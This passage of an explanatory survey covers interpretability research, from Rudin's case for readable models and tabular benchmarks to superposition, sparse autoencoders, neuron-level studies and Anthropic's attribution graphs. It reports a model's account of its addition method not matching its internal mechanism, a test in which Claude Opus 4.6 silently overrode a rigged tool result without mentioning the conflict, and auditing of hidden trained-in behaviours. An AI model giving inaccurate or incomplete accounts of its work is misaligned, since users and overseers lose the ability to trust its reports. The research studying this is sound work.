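Rudin concludes that when the stakes are high, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models whose workings they can read. COMPAS is again the main example. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge may not know this because the program is secret. With a short list of rules, the judge could see the omission at once.

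Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

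Other evidence supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older result by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. But *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate.

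In recent rankings, readable models have scored below some neural networks. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods for tables on the Elo scale used in chess. The best version of the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, scored 1292, while a neural network called RealMLP scored 1569. By the usual chess formula, the network would win about five out of six contests between them. In the November 2026 rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), the top places go to tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. Over 98 classification datasets, the leader won 81% of its comparisons, and a tuned linear model won 26%.

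A ranking of models doesn't show how large the gaps between them are, and these vary enormously between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the right cases with fewer false alarms. On one dataset, a readable linear model scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a leading opaque method, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932. One readable model's failure is therefore poor evidence that all of them will fail. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 kinds of readable model on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for classification, so a developer has to try several.

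Newer designs narrow the gap by putting a readable last step on top of an opaque network. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a design that makes predictions from past examples with visible weights. Its accuracy over 55 datasets was between 82.79% and 82.88%, compared with 82.91% for a closely matched opaque version and 83.33% for the best version of the same foundation model.

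Eisenberg and colleagues use linear rules to make predictions, whereas LIME uses them to explain another model's predictions. Their program fits one linear rule to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a second linear rule to the first rule's errors on them. The prediction is the sum of the two rules' outputs, so each input's stated contribution is exactly what it added to the score. Over 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model alone.

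The rationalisation objection doesn't apply to that final rule, since there is no second model for it to misrepresent. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how the inputs affected the choice of similar cases, or why the rule has its particular weights. Much like a doctor reading MYCIN's rules, a user can follow the step but can't see where it came from.

All these comparisons use tables whose columns people have already named. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but hopes to build some readability into those networks too. Fleisher reports that many developers see a similar advantage in translation and playing games. A single pixel or word fragment means little by itself, so a readable model of pictures or text would first have to find larger features that people can name.

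## Whether a network's parts have jobs that can be named

The loan network was easy to follow because both of its hidden neurons had clear jobs, such as measuring how far income exceeds debt. Explaining a larger network step by step would also require parts whose jobs can be named. Nobody assigns jobs to neurons during training, so researchers have to find out whether the neurons of a trained network have any.

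### An old argument about symbols and patterns

Philosophers argued over a version of this question before large networks existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed that neural networks were the wrong model of the mind because their states lack parts that can be recombined. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts resemble sentences, we would expect this, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Likewise, a program that works with symbols can get from "A and B" to "A" because the second is part of the first. A network might have one node for "A and B", another for "A", and a connection between them. But the first node doesn't contain the second, and the connection could just as easily have led to a node for "C".

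Paul Smolensky, Mozer's co-author on *Skeletonization*, replied that a network's states do have parts, but that these are patterns spread over many neurons. In his example, subtracting the pattern of activations for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that stands for coffee, as a hot brown liquid that touches porcelain and smells burnt. Starting with a can of coffee instead leaves a different pattern. So the network has something like a symbol for coffee, but the symbol changes with its context, and describing the network in terms of such symbols is only approximately right. Fodor answered, in a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin, that parts of this kind aren't really present when the network runs, and so can't cause anything.

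Fodor and Smolensky were arguing about human thought, but their doubts also apply to step-by-step explanations of a network's output. "Because the picture contains a cat's face" is a usable step only if the corresponding part of the network represents the same thing in other pictures, which Smolensky doubted, and helps to cause the output, which Fodor doubted. Researchers can now test the first condition by recording the part's activation on thousands of inputs, and the second by switching the part off.

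### A neuron for cats and cars

Explaining a network would be easiest if each neuron had one job, but early results suggested that few did. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If it is active when the network answers "cat", an explanation can't list "it found a cat's face" as a step, because a car could have produced the same activation.

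Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to write descriptions of neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

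The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally.) A case with two neurons and three features shows how this could work. Give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$\text{cat}=(1,\;0)\qquad \text{car}=(-0.5,\;0.87)\qquad \text{guitar}=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

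To store a picture, the network adds the directions of the features it contains. The two resulting numbers are the activations of the two neurons. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with 0. A picture of a cat gives (1, 0). The totals are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the picture exactly. A picture with a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right features at half strength. A picture with all three features gives (0, 0), so every reading is 0 and all three features are lost.

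This tradeoff is worthwhile if the features are rare. Suppose each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others. Then, among pictures with at least one feature, only about one in a hundred has more than one. If each feature appears in half of all pictures, that share rises to four in seven, and the readings are usually wrong.

The trouble for explanation comes from a freedom in the design. The readings depend only on the angles between the directions, so the whole triangle can turn without affecting them. After a turn of 60 degrees clockwise, the directions are

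$$\text{cat}=(0.5,\;-0.87)\qquad \text{car}=(0.5,\;0.87)\qquad \text{guitar}=(-1,\;0)$$

and the first neuron now responds equally to cats and cars. Nothing about cats and cars accounts for the pairing. Another turn would have paired cats with guitars, and the network would have worked just as well. If large networks are like this, asking what a single neuron does is the wrong question.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examines small artificial networks in which, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the origins of polysemanticity "can be fully understood". But a toy network can only show that superposition is possible. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is just one explanation of it. For example, two neurons have room for two features without superposition, but if the features'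 directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the second neuron still responds to both. A researcher could fix that by rotating the axes, without looking for hidden extra features.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they lose

Many researchers accepted superposition and built a tool to undo it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a short list of features. It has many more features than the layer has neurons, but training pushes it to use only a few of them at a time. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder gives each feature i a strength fᵢ, which is zero or positive, and a direction dᵢ, and training minimises

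$$\Big\|\,a-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\,\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the original activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Given enough pictures, an autoencoder with three features should recover the directions for cat, car and guitar from the two neurons above, whichever way the triangle is turned. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

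The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. Researchers usually measure the damage by putting the rebuilt activations into the model in place of the originals and checking how much the model's loss rises. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22%, and a loss of 2.0 to 14%. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who works on taking networks apart, argued that the rises in loss made the damage look smaller than it was. Reducing the loss takes more computing power as training goes on, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Measuring the damage in lost training, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model as poor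 as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a chain of features from input to output requires autoencoders in many layers, which could make the damage worse.

Leo Gao, who has built autoencoders, basically agreed, but wanted researchers to also judge them by how well people can explain each feature. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that the conversion into computing power was hard to get right and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an autoencoder. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. They may well be useful for finding out roughly what a model represents. For a step-by-step account of one output, however, an autoencoder has the weakness of any surrogate model. The named features belong to the autoencoder, and something it failed to rebuild may have determined the answer.

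A second problem is that plausible names may be too easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis picked out regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so a convincing label for one of its features can't describe a job that the feature acquired in training.

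These results mean that a sensible-looking label is weak evidence by itself. The features found in trained networks may still be real, since a method that finds patterns in noise may also find real ones. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against a stated alternative, such as the hypothesis that the same method would have found as much in a random network.

### Cammarata's reversal

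By 2026 some researchers suspected that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, helped make the case for superposition but has since turned against it. In an informal essay, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons mostly have understandable jobs and that researchers misread the early evidence of tangles.

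Part of that evidence was a circuit, a set of connected parts that perform an identifiable function. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found one in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was also the only such circuit they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

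Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames design faults that overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the results look even messier. Engineers have since improved the design of deep networks for reasons unrelated to interpretability. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

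Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. This is a fair test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. The small versions instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

A retrained network is a different network, as with Chu and colleagues' clothing classifiers. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original design, which still gives messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons as they developed. These neurons began to detect patterns related to the ones they already detected, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".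 Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs.

For modern language models, Cammarata offers an estimate. The neurons of these models are more complicated than the ones in the loan network. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a "gate" g and a second sum u, and combines them:

$$\text{activation}=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\times u$$

If g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is within 0.15 of zero for either value of u. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A large positive activation therefore adds a multiple of w, and a large negative activation subtracts one. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately because they can have different jobs.

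In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on these figures because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it and on what counts as a single job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit results sometimes listed an unrelated job for this neuron when it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, because the audit tool used only the text before the activation.

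### Measuring neurons by what they do

Two more detailed studies followed in November 2026. Both evaluate a neuron by its effects as well as by the texts that activate it, which bears on Fodor's objection that a part must have some causal effect.

The first, Goodfire's own *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons come in groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, that rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The effect on performance is modest, although it would look bigger in Bushnaq's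 terms, as wasted computing power.

They then asked how many jobs each neuron had. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used the result, and they grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

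Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model, given only the description, had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. Where the real activations were strong, putting the guesses in their place repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
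- A model wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass, since "American place names" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron ignored every other state. The second is much harder, because a description that is too broad will predict activations that never occur. The third shows that the descriptions can lead to new examples as well as summarise the old ones. Together, the tests provide far better evidence than a label that sounds right, and they partly provide what Méloux and colleagues asked for. All three work best where a neuron is strongly active. The study found that the model depended more on stronger activations and that descriptions fitted them more precisely.

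The second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, comes from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In it, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret a neuron mainly by what it adds to the running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active in questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although judged by its inputs it looks like another cat-and-car neuron. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not include the name.

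In the study's samples of what neurons contributed, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is evidence against the kind of shifting symbol that Smolensky described, at least on the output side. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so Smolensky was right that knowledge is spread over many units. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so each piece could still be interpreted.

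The study used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. The lens translates a model's internal state into words that state is likely to affect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the averages the lens relies on, and their improved version includes a filter for spurious words. Some neurons may therefore seem to add two concepts, or none, because of a fault in the lens.

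### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew more public attention than work on single neurons usually gets. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* quotes three researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

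Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire's measurements, published three weeks later, show that the essay was more than a hunch, but they don't resolve Hilton's objection. The 90% and 0.01% figures could both be right, because the first is the share of neurons with a recognisable job and the second is the share of the whole computation that anyone understands. The tiny *AlgZoo* networks, published by Hilton's organisation, are a reason for caution, since specialists have yet to explain some of them fully.

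The most detailed challenge is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. It repeated the first part of Goodfire's study on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

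| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also found that Goodfire's figure left out the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of those neurons. With them included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

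The router may also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are by sending similar tokens to the same expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not apply to that model.

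None of this refutes the claim that neurons have nameable jobs, because a model can have 286,000 active neurons, each with a job that can be named well. The authors accept this and plan to test the 90% figure separately. They also credit Transluce, a research organisation, with showing a year earlier that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for testing descriptions on gibberish, on prompts that malicious users write to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to pick up within a single prompt. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on unusual ones, and unexpected behaviour is what many people most want to explain. The post also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should tell people more than they would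 learn from reading the prompt. The Colorado neuron may not meet this standard, because hearing that it was active adds little if the prompt asks about Denver.

AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on the combinations were more complete and easier to understand. This fits Cammarata's view that old designs are messy, but it is also a case where the useful parts of a trained network were patterns rather than neurons, as Smolensky expected.

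Some of the disagreement is about what it means for a unit to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use, such as whether the unit's inputs belong together, whether it has a short description, and whether it plays one causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron's inputs don't belong together, but it arguably plays one causal role. So the 90% figure from October and the 1% figure from November measure different things, and neither is directly comparable to the 1.7% figure from 2023.

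### From named neurons to one answer

The new evidence weakens the black-box critique's claim that a network's quantities correspond to no human concepts. Most strong activations in the models studied so far seem to have an understandable description with some predictive value. But an explanation must also state how the named parts lead to the output. For example, a doctor who had read only a list of the 60 elements in MYCIN's rules would not have known why the program identified *Neisseria* as a possible cause of an infection.

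Naming a neuron only by its effect explains almost nothing. "It answered 'John' because a neuron that adds 'John' was active" is true, but it becomes informative only when someone adds what activated the neuron, such as a question about cracking passwords. Similarly, the overall description of the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" doesn't show which of the two the model found in a given text. A useful step in an explanation therefore has to state what the neuron responded to in that text and what it then changed. The modes in Goodfire's study come closer to this than a single label does.

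Length is still a problem. At one neuron per second, reading the names of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take more than three days. For a reply of three hundred tokens, it would take about two and three-quarter years. Most of those neurons probably have little to do with why the model produced one word rather than another, so someone has to select the ones that do. Attribution graphs are an attempt to make that selection by diagramming the features that influenced one another on the way to an output.

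Leaving out the weak activations is riskier for a single answer than for the average. Suppose two possible next words score 5.0 and 4.9 without the weak neurons. If those thousands of neurons together add 0.2 to the second score, the second word overtakes the first, though each neuron's share is tiny and no description covers it. The 2.9% is an average over many tokens and doesn't measure how often this happens. The neurons are also only part of the model. Other layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an account of the neurons alone would not show how the word "password" at the start of a question affected an activation at the end.

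Named neurons can be very useful even without a complete chain of steps from input to output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Artificially activating chosen neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

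## Tracing the internal steps behind a single answer

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that uses attribution graphs to trace how a network's named parts lead to a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024. For some prompts, the result is the closest thing yet to step-by-step logic read from inside a large network.

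### Building the graph

The researchers accepted the superposition hypothesis and considered the neurons too tangled to read, so they began by replacing them. They kept the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the layers of neurons do. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.
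2. They run the original model on a prompt and rebuild that run out of features. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes". The attention layers keep the settings they had in the original run.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output.
4. They delete the features and connections that made little difference to the output.
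5. They label the remaining features, mainly by reading text that activates them, and gather similar ones into groups.
6. They change a group's activations in the original model and check whether the output and the other features respond as the graph predicts.

The contributions in the third step are exact, for much the same reason that the loan network turned into a single formula once it was clear which neurons were on. With attention fixed and the neurons replaced, only weighted sums lie between one feature and the next. If feature s has activation $a_s$, and all the paths from it to feature t have a combined weight of $w_{s\to t}$, then the total input to t is

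$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose t is a feature that makes "Austin" a likely next word. Using invented numbers, features for Texas have an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5, so they contribute 3.0. Features for naming a capital contribute 1.5, features for Dallas contribute 0.4 directly, and error nodes contribute 0.6. The total is 5.5, with 55% from the Texas features and 11% from the error nodes, whose contents are unidentified. If researchers switched off the Texas features, the graph would predict a total of 2.5. In their tests, researchers usually reverse a group's activation instead, which here would give a total of −0.5 and turn the "Austin" feature off.

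Real graphs are much bigger, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers had to group the nodes by hand to make the diagrams readable, because no automatic method was good enough. They chose the groups and labels before running the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

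### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then identified the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then activate features that promote "Austin".

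Lindsey and colleagues tested each part of this account. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. In their best test, they replaced the middle step by swapping the Texas features for California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, though for some of these they had to activate the new features more strongly.

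The Dallas graph meets two of the conditions for a sequential logic: its steps have an order (features influence only later features), and anyone can understand them. Its rules are less satisfactory. A large weight links Dallas to Texas, but the graph contains no further reason for the link, just as MYCIN contained none for its rules. But the Sacramento result supports a rule that covers more than one case: a state and a request for its capital lead to that state's capital.

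The result is also strong evidence that the Texas step helps cause the answer, but not that it is the only cause. The graph contains connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so the explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a faithful account of part of what happened.

### Adding 36 and 59

The model adds two-digit numbers by combining several routes. One route finds the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum and activate features for totals near 92. The answer is 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

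The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A single feature cannot recognise every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. It only adds an amount for the first number to an amount for the second, and switches on if the total T is high enough. Such totals always satisfy

$$T(1,4)+T(2,3)=T(1,3)+T(2,4)$$

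because both sides add up the same four amounts. If the feature is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations before it can represent their sum.

Interventions supported the division into routes. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit route and left the estimate of size mostly intact, while suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into patterns in the wrong answers. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

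Text that contains no visible addition provides better evidence for a general rule. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, the publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The same feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The last-digit route is close to a sequence of logical steps. The estimate of size is harder to follow, because its labels go from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "near 92", although 36 + 60 is 96. The labels are loose names for features that respond to a range of numbers, and only someone who goes back to the weights can make sense of the step.

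When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model reached 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as before. They think its explanation doesn't match because the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever weights gave correct answers.

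### Several routes to one word

The two routes in the addition case run in parallel, and neither depends on the other. A step-by-step explanation can describe them in either order, as long as both come before the conclusion, as with the two premises of a proof.

The Dallas case fits the idea of a sequence less well because its two routes lead to the same word. In the invented example, the "Austin" feature still had a total of 2.5 without Texas. If 2.0 were enough to make "Austin" the most likely word, the answer would be the same without Texas, even though Texas best explains it. Removing one route from a weighted sum may change only how likely the answer is, whereas a sequence fails if any step is removed.

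Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". In a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one route led from the name to basketball and another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. When a user tried to trick the model into a harmful reply, some features promoted the reply and others promoted a refusal. Shone and Dunlap, who studied neurons in open models, also found that a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths. A faithful explanation of such answers has to include how much each route contributed, which a list of steps leaves out.

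A model's plan for a later word can also influence the words before it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line and helped produce "like" in the second. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always work this way, or the transcoder may lack the features.

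### How often the method works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues judged that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that had worked, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained researcher could usually get the overall picture of one graph in an hour or two, not counting tests. At that rate, explaining every token of a 300-token reply would take 300 to 600 hours, and most of the graphs would probably be unsatisfying.

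Error nodes limit every graph because they have no incoming connections, so the trace stops wherever one of them made an important contribution. By design, they also make the rebuilt run match the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness. A transcoder with useless features would match just as well if its error nodes were large enough.

A fairer check is to run the imitation without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model. Using only the features from their largest transcoder, the imitation predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They had left out the easiest tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher.

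A more basic omission is that the method doesn't explain attention. It copies the attention settings from the original run, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. In one French prompt, the model had to give the opposite of "petit" (small). The graph contains features for smallness, opposites and largeness. But the features for opposites seem to affect the answer mainly by changing which tokens the attention layers draw on, and the method cannot show this step, which is the one a person would want explained.

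The tests have some of the same limitations. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed during their interventions too. They also held the neuron layers in the edited range to preset values, so some of the predicted effects on other features were bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

### Newer models and other building blocks

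Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making these graphs for models with public weights. The library, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users set a feature to any value and observe the effect. According to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have collaborated to replicate and extend the original results.

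By 2026 Anthropic was using attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour in much more capable models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

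In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" became active when the model processed the question and was still active when it called the tool. Both that feature and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result influenced the final answer, but the 91 feature had more effect. This is a contrastive explanation of why the model gave 491 and not 492. It is more useful than the explanation of 36 + 59, because a user who saw only the correct answer would have assumed that it came from the tool.

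Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their procedure also works with a model's own neurons in place of a transcoder's features, and Tigges and colleagues have since traced how neurons in a large open model affect one another. Using neurons removes the worry that the features belong to the transcoder and not to the model, but the graphs still have to leave out most of the activity.

### Turning activations into sentences

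Reading an attribution graph takes training. Other researchers have tried to translate a model's internal state directly into ordinary language. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such training can only use examples where researchers have some way of knowing what the activations contain.

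Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids this by using two modified copies of the model. One copy receives the activations at a single token and writes a description of them. The other reads the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description against the truth and have to judge it by how much of the activation it preserves. They score this with

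$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The descriptions in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

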